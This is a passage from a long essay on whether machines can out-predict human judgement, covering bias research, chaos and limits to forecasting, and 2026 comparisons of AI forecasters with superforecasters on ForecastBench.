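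The error equation shows how ignoring information can improve predictions. A formula with many adjustable weights changes with the sample of past cases used to fit it, and this scatter adds to its error just as noise does. Suppose a flexible formula has no bias but has a squared scatter of 40/n after fitting to n cases, while a fixed simple rule has no scatter and a bias of 1. With 10 cases, the flexible formula's error is 4 and the simple rule's is 1. Their errors are equal at 40 cases, and at 400 the flexible formula's error is 0.1 while the simple rule's is still 1. The flexible formula would be the best one if its user knew the right weights, but it can do worse than the simple rule when the user has to estimate them from too little data.

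This is a good argument against assuming that the most elaborate method is the best. I don't think it gives much support to human judgement, since a simple rule is also an algorithm and a machine can apply it without getting tired. It does suggest that simple rules will be harder for machines to improve on where there are few comparable past cases.

### The "all-seeing eye"

Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016) raise a more radical objection in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*. They argue that research on bias depends on an observer, usually the scientist, who already knows what matters in a situation and marks people down for missing it.

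Their best example is an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. Viewers count the passes in a film of people playing with a basketball, and many fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene and thump their chest. Kahneman took this as evidence that people can be blind to the obvious. Felin and colleagues reply that a viewer told to look for a gorilla would presumably have lost count of the passes. The viewers could also have missed the players' hair colour or the large letters painted on the wall. Each of these is obvious to someone looking for it, and missing the gorilla is a result of doing the assigned task well.

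In the later debate, the psychologist David Funder answers that a detached observer could watch the film twice and see both, so people can still be right or wrong about what the scene contains. Felin and his co-authors respond with the example of a murder in a lecture hall. A detective could record cigar butts, text messages and seating plans without end, but nothing in these facts marks any of them as a clue, so the detective needs a hypothesis to know where to look.

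Both sides seem right to me, about different things. The question of how many passes there were has a correct answer, and an observer needn't be all-seeing to find it. But we can't learn from the count whether that was the right question to ask. Forecasting tournaments have the same limitation, because forecasters answer only the questions the organisers choose. A machine could win every tournament and still be poor at noticing what nobody had thought to ask about.

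Even deciding that two questions are the same takes judgement. Keith Stanovich, who defends the research on bias, says in the debate that most participants endorse the rules they broke once someone explains them. Barry Schwartz cites a contrary study by Deborah Frisch, who gave people pairs of problems that Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky regarded as the same problem worded two ways. Most of those who had answered the two versions differently still insisted that they were different problems when they saw them together.

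Rahnev and Denison (2018) review many findings that people fall short of the optimum in perceptual tasks. They conclude that perception researchers should stop emphasising whether behaviour is optimal and try to explain all behaviour in these tasks, whether optimal or not.

### The Linda problem

It seems possible to identify one kind of mistake without an outside observer. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman told people about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Between 80% and 90% chose the second. That answer breaks a basic rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and that Linda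 resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller.

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford use this case against the charge of an all-seeing eye. The beliefs conflict with each other, whatever Linda actually does for a living, so the standard is internal. The Brier score shows the cost. Suppose someone gives "bank teller" 20% and "feminist bank teller" 40%. Changing both to 30% lowers the total of the two scores in every possible case:

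| What Linda turns out to be | 20% and 40% | 30% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Not a bank teller | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| A bank teller, not a feminist | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| A feminist bank teller | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The critics deny that people hold these beliefs. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argues that most so-called errors of this kind don't violate probability theory, partly because many statisticians apply probability only to repeated events and Linda is a single case. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, offer the simpler explanation that "probable" in ordinary speech can mean plausible or supported by the evidence. Listeners assume that the description of Linda is relevant, which it wouldn't be under the mathematical reading, so they take the word in one of these other senses.

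Eighteen students in Munich tried the problem, and 15 of them broke the rule. The students then had to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. The sample is tiny, and since the students explained the word after answering, some may have been making sense of an answer they had already given.

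The two camps eventually ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers, later of the Good Judgment Project, as referee. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description, which leaves less doubt about the meaning of "probable". Separate groups judged separate descriptions. Ralph Hertwig suspected the word "and", since "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only those who are both. The experiments therefore also tried "and are" and "who are", and varied the number of other categories, such as teachers, that each person had to judge as well. These were the average estimates:

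| Description | One other category | No others | Five others, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| The same with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| The same with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Hertwig's wordings removed the effect when people judged a single description by itself. When they had other categories to compare it with, the effect appeared under every wording in the table. Kahneman thought people reason analytically about an item on its own but judge by resemblance when they compare items. He and Hertwig still disagreed at the end.

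*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that experiments designed to remove such confusions usually find 10% to 50% of people breaking the rule, well below the original figure but reliably above zero. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) notes that the effect also appears in questions about sports, politics and natural events. Proponents of the obsolescence argument can therefore count incoherence as a real human failing, though a less common one than the Linda figures suggest. But coherence is a weak standard, because someone who gives a 99% chance to a candidate who then loses, and 1% to the rival who wins, still meets it.

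### Ranking without an optimum

Much of this dispute is beside the point when the aim is only to choose between two forecasters. Suppose that on the information available to either of them an event has probability p, and they say a and b. The irreducible term is the same for both, so it cancels, and the difference between their expected Brier scores is

(a − p)² − (b − p)².

We can tell which forecaster was closer to p without knowing p, by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes of many events. If p is 0.7 and the forecasts are 65% and 50%, the expected scores are 0.2125 and 0.25. On a series of independent questions like this one, the better forecaster's lead would grow to twice its standard error after about 54 questions. Real questions are often related, so a real contest would need more.

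We can compare forecasters' records in large worlds as well as small ones. Nobody can calculate the true probability of a coup, but after enough elections, coups and price changes, one forecaster will have a better record than another on the questions asked. For judgements of this kind, the obsolescence argument requires only that comparison. If it claims that machines score better on the same events, rather than that they come closer to the optimum, most of the objections about optimality lose their force.

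Knowing only that a system predicts better than people supports the takeover argument less than knowing how much better it predicts. David Manheim compares this to chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. A grandmaster who loses to a computer can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly or vastly better. People found out by having chess programs play each other. The programs became vastly better than the best humans around a decade after the computer Deep Blue's victory.

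Likewise, a forecasting contest can't show that it's possible to predict better than the best humans until something does. If the best humans score 0.097 and a machine scores 0.080 on the same questions, where lower is better, the human score could be improved by at least 0.017. It could be improved by at most 0.097, because no score is below zero. The ranking is compatible with any value between those limits.

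### Where nobody can keep score

Even a ranking is impossible for questions of value, such as how long a burglar should spend in prison. A machine could predict which sentence a judge will choose, and we could check that prediction, but a perfect record wouldn't show that the judge's sentences were right. Kahneman's hope that a program could learn what people want by watching their choices has the same problem. We could check its predictions of their next choices, but a correct prediction wouldn't show that the choice was a good one.

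Other questions have factual answers that nobody ever learns. Nobody will observe what would have happened if a government had not gone to war, and a conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met. Scoring forecasters by their agreement with experts is a poor substitute, because it penalizes them for being right when the experts are wrong.

Manheim describes how this could happen in medicine. Suppose doctors examine 100 scans and find 20 of the 25 cancers. If their verdicts are used as the answer key, a machine that finds all 25 is marked as having five false alarms and scores 95%, while one that misses the same five cancers as the doctors scores 100%. Someone could correct the key by checking on the patients a year later, though Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Treatment recommendations are harder to check, because if a machine recommends a drug that doctors think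 is wrong, they won't prescribe it, and there will be no outcome to show whether the machine was right.

These gaps are a bigger problem for the obsolescence argument than for the takeover argument, because the obsolescence argument covers human judgement in general. A machine's record on elections is some reason to trust it about a question that will never resolve, but nobody can test that extrapolation. The takeover argument is mostly about markets, votes and battles, where outcomes are easy to observe. A predictor with a large lead in these areas could give its owner an advantage even if nobody had measured the lead beforehand.

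## How much better than the best humans any predictor could be

Unlike the obsolescence argument, the takeover argument depends on a predictor being able to do much better than the best human forecasters. Contest scores can't show how much better a predictor could be, so people have looked for evidence in the mathematics of chaos, weather models and comparisons between simple and sophisticated forecasts.

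### The claim that people are already close

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why machines far outperform people at chess and why they expect this to happen in few other areas. Chess rewards long sequences of fast calculation, and people calculate slowly. Most important tasks don't demand such speed, and for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many other areas, chance accounts for nearly all the error that trained people still make.

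They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, which depends partly on foreseeing how a listener will react. The condition about self-interest matters because some tests of persuasion measure only whether people believe a claim, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

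The essay sets out a worldview and doesn't measure the irreducible error in either area. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A generous allowance, such as letting the human team correct its calibration with a formula, would make their claim much harder to refute.

Lawrence (2016), in *machine learning futures 6*, gives a more general reason to expect a limit on prediction. Neither people nor machines can simulate the whole world, so both use simplified models of it. Because these models differ from the world, each step of a forecast adds a little uncertainty, until "things become too misty to compute any more". Beyond that point, more computing power doesn't help. Lawrence compares this to machine tools, which long ago became more precise than any human hand but will never be infinitely precise.

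Bostrom thinks the best possible predictor would be far better than any human. Lawrence tends to agree, and the comparison doesn't suggest that people are close to the limit. But he doubts that the results will be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggests. He points out that machines already predict the weather far better than people do, and that nobody finds this unimaginable.

Lawrence returned to the subject in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026). In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every law of nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the future from them. He used it to argue that we need probability because we lack the laws, the data and the computing power to do the same. Lawrence asks whether proving that even one of these gaps can never be closed would rule out such an intellect, and says he doesn't know.

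### Chaos and the prediction horizon

For one class of systems, mathematics gives a definite answer. A system is chaotic if small errors in our knowledge of its present state grow exponentially. An error that starts at δ has grown after time t to

δe^(λt),

where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest we can tolerate. Setting δe^(λt) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

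t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and we can tolerate an error eight times the initial one. The error reaches that size after three doublings, so the forecast horizon is six days. Making our measurements a thousand times better extends the horizon by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

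This limit is severe if errors double every two days, but if they double every two years, the same thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by about 20 years. We therefore can't use the formula to work out how far ahead anyone could foresee a war or a recession until somebody has measured how fast errors grow in politics or economics, if a single rate even exists there.

The limit can also be stricter than the formula implies. In the atmosphere, small-scale errors may grow faster than large-scale ones, so each improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement adds five days and each later one adds half as much as the one before, all the improvements together can never add more than ten days.

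In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson use chaos to question the assumption that there is ample room to improve on human performance. They write that a task can leave little room either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that nothing could do it well. Chaotic systems belong in the second group because some uncertainty always remains and grows quickly. Quantum physics guarantees a little uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and an error the width of an atom needs only about 33 doublings to reach a metre. If a ball's path is so sensitive that errors double ten times a second, that takes a little over three seconds.

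Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the details aren't. For example, we can't predict whether it will rain in Paris a year from today, but we can look up how often it rains there at that time of year. In some systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably. They also suggest that chaos may protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if this affects what people do, even a superintelligence couldn't foresee every reaction. They say it is at least partly unsolved whether chaos in neurons has much effect on behaviour.

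The post drew several objections on the discussion site LessWrong. One reader pointed out that a system could be far more capable than we are without being omniscient, for example by imitating ten trillion unusually able people, each running at a hundred times human speed. This is a good reply about capability in general, but it is less convincing about prediction, because all those people might face the same limit on how far ahead they can predict.

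Other readers argued that an intelligent system doesn't have to predict everything it deals with. People cope with the weather partly by building houses that hold up in any weather, and a good pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is easy to control. A good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. One reader argued that chaotic systems can even be steered, since a tiny push can have a large effect. Others replied that whoever pushes must still predict what the push will do, must keep pushing, and may face opponents who correct for each push. People also often manipulate each other without modelling anyone's neurons.

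These objections make a capable machine look more dangerous than Heninger and Johnson suggest, but they give less support to the argument that starts from prediction. A pinball player succeeds by looking a second ahead and reacting quickly. If power comes mainly from repeated short-range forecasts and fast correction, a large lead in long-range forecasting doesn't provide it.

### The two-week weather limit

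Weather is a good place to test claims about the limits on prediction because meteorologists have spent 60 years studying how forecast errors grow. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report on an early computer model of the atmosphere. Errors in that model doubled every five days, and the two-week limit was extrapolated from that rate. Edward Lorenz made the idea famous in 1969 with what became known as the butterfly effect. Later simulations that assumed a perfect model put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

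Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they took a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere, ran a forecast and compared it with the actual weather. They then worked backwards through the model to find how each starting value had contributed to the error, adjusted the values slightly, and repeated the process over longer and longer periods. The adjustments reduced the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and never by less than 77%. In 61 cases that they tuned over 32 days, the forecast for day 15 was about as accurate as an ordinary forecast for day 5, and some skill remained until about day 33.

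Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the tuning used the weather they were meant to predict. At most, they show that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the weather for a month. Even this is uncertain, because the adjustments might compensate for GraphCast's own flaws instead of correcting errors in our estimate of the atmosphere's state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on day four.

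Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), supports the doubt. They left the starting conditions alone, adjusted GraphCast itself, and got a similar improvement. They then adjusted both, but changed the starting conditions only when the change also helped Pangu-Weather. This reduced the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, so these corrections are more likely to reflect the real atmosphere, though they still depend on hindsight.

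The version of GraphCast in these experiments also divides the world into cells one degree across, about 110 kilometres at the equator. These cells are too large to represent individual thunderstorms, so the experiments can't test whether errors at that scale grow fast enough to impose the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim claim only to have extended the limit for large weather patterns. Usable forecasts still don't reach beyond two weeks, but it now seems less likely that the limit is a law of nature.

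### Diminishing returns in sport, films and family life

Nobody has equations of motion for football or family life, so researchers estimate how predictable they are by looking for diminishing returns. If the most sophisticated methods barely beat the simplest ones, there may be little room for better predictions.

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting and prediction markets with simple formulas on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. The football formula starts from the 58% of games that home teams win and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent winning percentages. If the home team has won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 50%, the formula gives the home team a 70.5% chance of winning. For films, the formula uses the number of screens and web searches in the week before opening.

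The table gives the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. For forecasts of who will win, the average squared error is the Brier score.

| What they predicted | Same forecast every time | Simple formula | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, who wins | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Football, points difference | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, who wins | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
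| Films, opening revenue (log scale) | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The market beat the formula by 3% on football points and 6% on films. A simple average of predictions from an online football contest was only 1% worse than the market. Goel and colleagues conclude that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

They considered the objection that football leagues keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard for any method to predict. When they looked only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, the market's error was 13.0 points and the formula's was 13.5, still a small difference. They conceded that a small edge can be worth a lot to someone who bets thousands of times, but doubted that a few percentage points would matter much in politics or business, where any one forecast is only part of a decision.

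The film results suggest that the best methods can perform almost equally well even when both are far better than weaker ones. On the log scale, an error of 1.90 means a prediction was off by a factor of about 6.7. Screens and searches reduced that factor to about 2.0, and the market reduced it to 1.9. But the study compares methods that people were already using. If the bettors and the formula both lack some information, their scores will be close whether or not a better predictor could find it.

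Social scientists ran a larger test, the Fragile Families Challenge, using data from a long-running study of American children and their families. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including eviction and a parent losing a job, and how the organisers scored them on data the teams hadn't seen. In the results the organisers published in 2020, the best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in two of the outcomes and about a twentieth in the other four, hardly better than a regression with four predictors. About 6% of the families had been evicted. Predicting a 6% chance of eviction for every family gives a Brier score of 0.056, and explaining a twentieth of the variation lowers it only to about 0.054.

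In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families to find out why such predictions fail. The reason affects how accurate any predictor could be. No analysis of the survey could have revealed that a parent would fall ill a year after the last one, but a better questionnaire could have asked whether a neighbour helps a child with homework every evening. Both would look like irreducible error to a team that has only the survey.

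*Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that language models could predict the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from short essays they had written as children. These predictions were about as accurate as those based on genetic data or expert assessments, or more accurate. The people and outcomes differ from those in the Fragile Families study, so this doesn't overturn that study's result. But a limit on prediction that researchers measure with questionnaires may not apply to a system that can also use text.

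In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin and colleagues (2016) tried to separate luck from skill, meaning the appeal of a post and its author, in the spread of Twitter posts. They added information about posts and authors to a series of statistical models to see whether the predictions kept improving. Their best models explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. In simulations, slight uncertainty about a post's appeal left a good deal of the variation unpredictable, even with perfect knowledge of the network. This is some of the better evidence for a low ceiling on prediction because it offers a mechanism. How far a post spreads depends on who happens to see it first, and small differences at the start multiply.

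### A ceiling need not be close

Sotala replies to all such arguments that a limit on prediction doesn't show that humans are near it. In Tetlock's early research, experts were no better than attentive newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, blamed the world's unpredictability rather than the experts, and called the task "simply impossible". If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, they argued, the twentieth century would have been very different, in ways nobody could have known.

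Superforecasters later made predictions 300 days ahead that were more accurate than other forecasters' predictions 100 days ahead. Kahneman and Klein were writing about longer periods, so they may still be right about those. But events were evidently predictable further ahead than ordinary forecasters could manage. Sotala adds that some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably weren't weighing vastly more factors than everyone else. He infers that modest improvements in a forecaster's model of events can make predictions much more accurate.

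Sotala also argues that what counts as predictable depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory they could use to decide what to measure. More recently, computer models using only the Facebook pages people had liked predicted those people's personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. In the revised version of the paper, Sotala lists three limits on long-term forecasts: uncertain data, an uncertain model and the time available for computing. A machine could plausibly improve on people in all three.

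Sotala's argument establishes less than the takeover argument requires. Its best evidence is the gap between ordinary and elite forecasters, but elite forecasters may already have made most of the possible improvement, in which case the next improvement will be much smaller.

### Evenly matched contests and questions of understanding

The disagreement revived in 2026, when Reeves, one of the researchers behind the football study, and Scott Alexander argued about how far AI forecasters could go. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves (2026) thinks most of what we want to predict is about as hard to forecast as next month's weather. He expects AI to become slightly better than people at forecasting and wildly better at most other things. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat chess as the exception, and thinks the exception is forecasting. If a machine failed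 to dominate forecasting, he argues, we would learn as little about its abilities as if it failed to dominate Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

If Reeves is right, the first premise of the takeover argument from prediction is false, though someone could still fear a takeover by a machine that is superhuman at everything else. He writes that not even a superintelligence could do much better than a simple rule at picking winners, but he adds in a footnote that he means the next couple of years and that the claim may not hold for a real superintelligence. The first premise is about the best possible predictor, so this narrower claim doesn't refute it.

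Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, replies that sport is a misleading guide because leagues work hard to make it unpredictable. Salary caps and draft systems even out the talent, and nobody would watch a game that the tallest player always won. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and in the football study the market beat that by only about 0.04. On Metaculus, a forecasting site whose questions are mostly about geopolitics, professional forecasters beat 0.25 by 0.13.

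This shows that politics is more predictable than football, but not that there is more room to improve on the best humans. Some political questions are easy, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, and people already get those right. The professionals' score was 0.13 better than 0.25, which is 0.12, so no forecaster could beat them by more than 0.12. The market's score of 0.21 on football leaves more error, but most of that is probably luck.

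Alexander's more interesting suggestion is that better understanding would nearly settle some questions. His example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who really understood AI would know how far current methods can go, and someone who really understood economics would know whether cheap machine labour replaces workers or makes them more valuable. He thinks almost no irreducible uncertainty would remain. That seems too strong, because laws and wars before 2050 could also affect the answer. A clearer example is whether a new alloy will crack under a given load, because chance has little effect on the result. A layperson can only guess, but an engineer with a good theory can be nearly certain.

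The events that matter most to the takeover argument differ in what makes them hard to predict. Predicting whether a weapon will work is largely a matter of understanding. Elections, markets and battles are contests, which can become unpredictable even without a league to even out the teams. Parties change their policies when they fall behind, and generals avoid battles they expect to lose. In markets, as Goel and colleagues explain, anyone who can beat the current price has a reason to trade until the price reflects what they know. The price changes that remain are hard for the present participants to predict. A newcomer with better information could still profit, but we can't work out from past prices alone how much better a predictor could be.

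### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He also tries to estimate how much better than them any forecaster could be, though he admits nobody can do so convincingly. On his scale, always saying 50% scores −20, an average person 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters with good tools, at 40 to 50. He guessed some of these scores from rough calculations, partly with help from AI. He describes the scale as logarithmic, so equal distances on it don't mean equal gains in accuracy.

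He gets his lowest ceiling, 56, from the football and film study. He assumes that the best possible machine would improve on the best humans by as much as the markets improved on the simple formulas, then converts that gain to his scale. But the study measured one improvement that people had already made, which is no reason to expect the next one to be the same size or to be the last.

For the second estimate, Alexander assumes that machines will beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats the professionals. With Samotsvety at 50, 15 points above the professionals, the ceiling for machines is 65. The 50 comes from the team's own published record, which he calls something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. Starting from 40, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 45.

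The starting point is uncertain as well. Alexander treats the Metaculus professionals as superforecasters, but Good Judgment says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that they are not the same group. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, certifies its own Superforecasters and has a commercial interest in the distinction. If its combined forecasts are better than those of the Metaculus professionals, the human starting point should be above 35, which leaves less room for a predictor to improve on it.

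Alexander's highest figure, 85, comes from an analogy with chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, removing one of its pawns was enough to give the human back the advantage. Today's programs can give up about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three, which he takes to be about three times the gap between the champion and an average grandmaster. He supposes that the best forecasters are also three such gaps below the best possible. The arithmetic is loose, since three gaps of 15 points above a Samotsvety score of 50 would give 95, not 85, and three gaps of 5 points above a score of 40 would give 55.

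Some of Alexander's readers objected that chess programs can practise against themselves millions of times, while a forecaster has to wait for events. He replies that this affects how hard it is to build a superhuman machine, not how far people are from the best possible play. He is right, but a more serious difference is that chess has no chance or hidden information, so only calculation separates a grandmaster from perfect play. Forecasting an election also involves facts that nobody has and events that haven't happened yet. The gap between grandmasters and perfect play therefore can't show that a predictor could be much better than the best human forecasters.

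To explain what his scores would mean, Alexander imagines a prediction market that gives 50% to an event that will happen. On average, machines at his three ceilings would give it 54%, 56% and 62%. These improvements are larger than they look. Suppose a calibrated machine takes many questions that the market puts at 50% and gives 64% to half of them and 36% to the rest. Of the events that happen, 64% will come from the first group, so the machine's average forecast for them is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. The same calculation works for the other two ceilings.

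| Ceiling on Alexander's scale | Average forecast for events that happen | How a machine could divide the 50% questions | Brier score, against the market's 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 |
| 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 |
| 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 0.19 |

Even at the lowest ceiling, a machine could predict well above chance on questions that look like coin flips to experienced traders. This would be a real advantage, but the machine would be nothing like Laplace's all-knowing intellect. It would still get one in four of these questions wrong at the highest ceiling, so a plan that depended on ten such forecasts all coming true would usually fail.

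Alexander also expects a much better forecaster to be better at noticing dangers that nobody has thought to open a market on, such as a new pandemic that nobody is worried about yet. His three estimates leave this skill out, and a predictor could surpass humans by much more at it than at forecasting.

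## How AI forecasters compare with top human forecasters in 2026

In mid-2025 the best AI systems were still clearly worse than the best human forecasters. During 2026 they became roughly as good, and most of the argument since then has been about whether the contests between them were fair.

Matching top human forecasters may be enough for the obsolescence argument, since machines are so much cheaper. But it doesn't establish the takeover argument's second premise, that machines can forecast much better than the best people.

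### How an AI forecaster works

The forecasting site Metaculus runs some of the simplest AI forecasters in these contests. Each bot searches for recent news and puts a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines, which includes a note that the world usually changes slowly. Following the prompt, a language model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no and one way it could turn out to be yes, and then gives a probability. The bot repeats this five times and submits a combination of the answers, which removes some of the model's inconsistency.

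The leading entrants add more steps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the Cassi AI system that led its ForecastBench contest in July first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries. If the question is whether a central bank will cut interest rates, the smaller ones might be where inflation is heading and what the bank's committee members have said lately. The system then collects articles, discards the stale and irrelevant ones, and gives the rest to several language models, which each make a forecast. Another model uses their reasoning to produce a final probability.

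Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. In Telling the Future (2026), de Neufville retracts that claim. Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board for one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. De Neufville used to think that human judgement would keep people ahead, but now suspects that people often use judgement as a shortcut, in place of analysis that would take too long. AI forecasters still can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and can be too confident in their reasoning.

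### Keeping the answers secret

A language model may have read about an event in training, in which case its "forecast" is only recall. The safest remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, though this means waiting for the answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions whose answers nobody knew when the forecasters submitted their predictions.

Developers who want quick results use backtesting, which means giving a system only the information available on some past date and asking it to predict what happened next. They can rerun the same question with different instructions as often as they like, which isn't possible with a human forecaster who remembers the answer. But later information can easily leak in and spoil the test. A web page with an old date may contain a later correction, or the model may have been trained on more information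 about the period than its developers think. The three contests below all used live questions, whose outcomes were not yet known.

AI forecasters can also copy human forecasts. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots, but ForecastBench shows entrants the current market price on questions from prediction markets, which has caused considerable trouble.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes forecasting rounds that start every two weeks, with scores updated nightly. A program writes half the questions, called dataset questions, from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. The two halves count equally.

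The human score comes from the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who each forecast once, in July 2024. The latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts all scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score that the market price earned on the same questions (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved, and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on later questions, is −0.0220. Lower scores are better, so Cassi is ahead by 0.0047.

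The public leaderboard converts an adjusted score a into an index out of 100:

index = 100 × (1 − √(a + C)),

where C is the market's average Brier score over all the market questions so far. In August C was 0.0769, which gives the superforecasters 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. In April, when the market had found the questions easier, the same superforecaster forecasts had an index of 80.3, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* could point to a comfortable lead over the nearest AI system, at 75.8. The human index fell by almost five points without anyone changing a forecast, so it makes no sense to compare an index from one month with an index from another.

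The institute's July finding of parity was about overall accuracy. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, since a slightly worse system could easily produce them. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary scores. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above them.

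AI forecasters reached parity with superforecasters sooner than most people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extended the trend and projected parity in November 2026. In a survey published in February, superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. The survey respondents may still be right, because beating the benchmark is harder than matching it.

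### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, the company that certifies Superforecasters, replied within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, objects that the institute compares AI systems that improve every month with human performance from 2024. The institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

The age of the human baseline matters if people have improved since it was measured, or if the adjustment for question difficulty is wrong. People may well have improved, since the best forecasters now use AI for research. Dominus also found a weakness in the adjustment. Forecasters tend to do better against the market when the market is unsure, so a lucky mix of questions could make one side look better than it is. But correcting for the mix that the superforecasters faced changes their score by only 0.0006, which is too little to matter.

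Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although controlled trials have shown that teams beat individuals. This is a fair point about how superforecasters normally work, but the baseline is the median of 39 people, which is usually more accurate than a typical member of the group. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with a crowd. Since Cassi's system is itself a crowd of models, the contest is now closer to one crowd against another, though neither resembles a team of superforecasters debating questions for a week.

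The choice of questions is harder to defend. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says anyone can settle these from a database, while its clients ask about new risks with little data. Several superforecasters made a similar point in the February survey, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One added that with enough entries, some machine would eventually beat the human score by chance.

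### Beating the price

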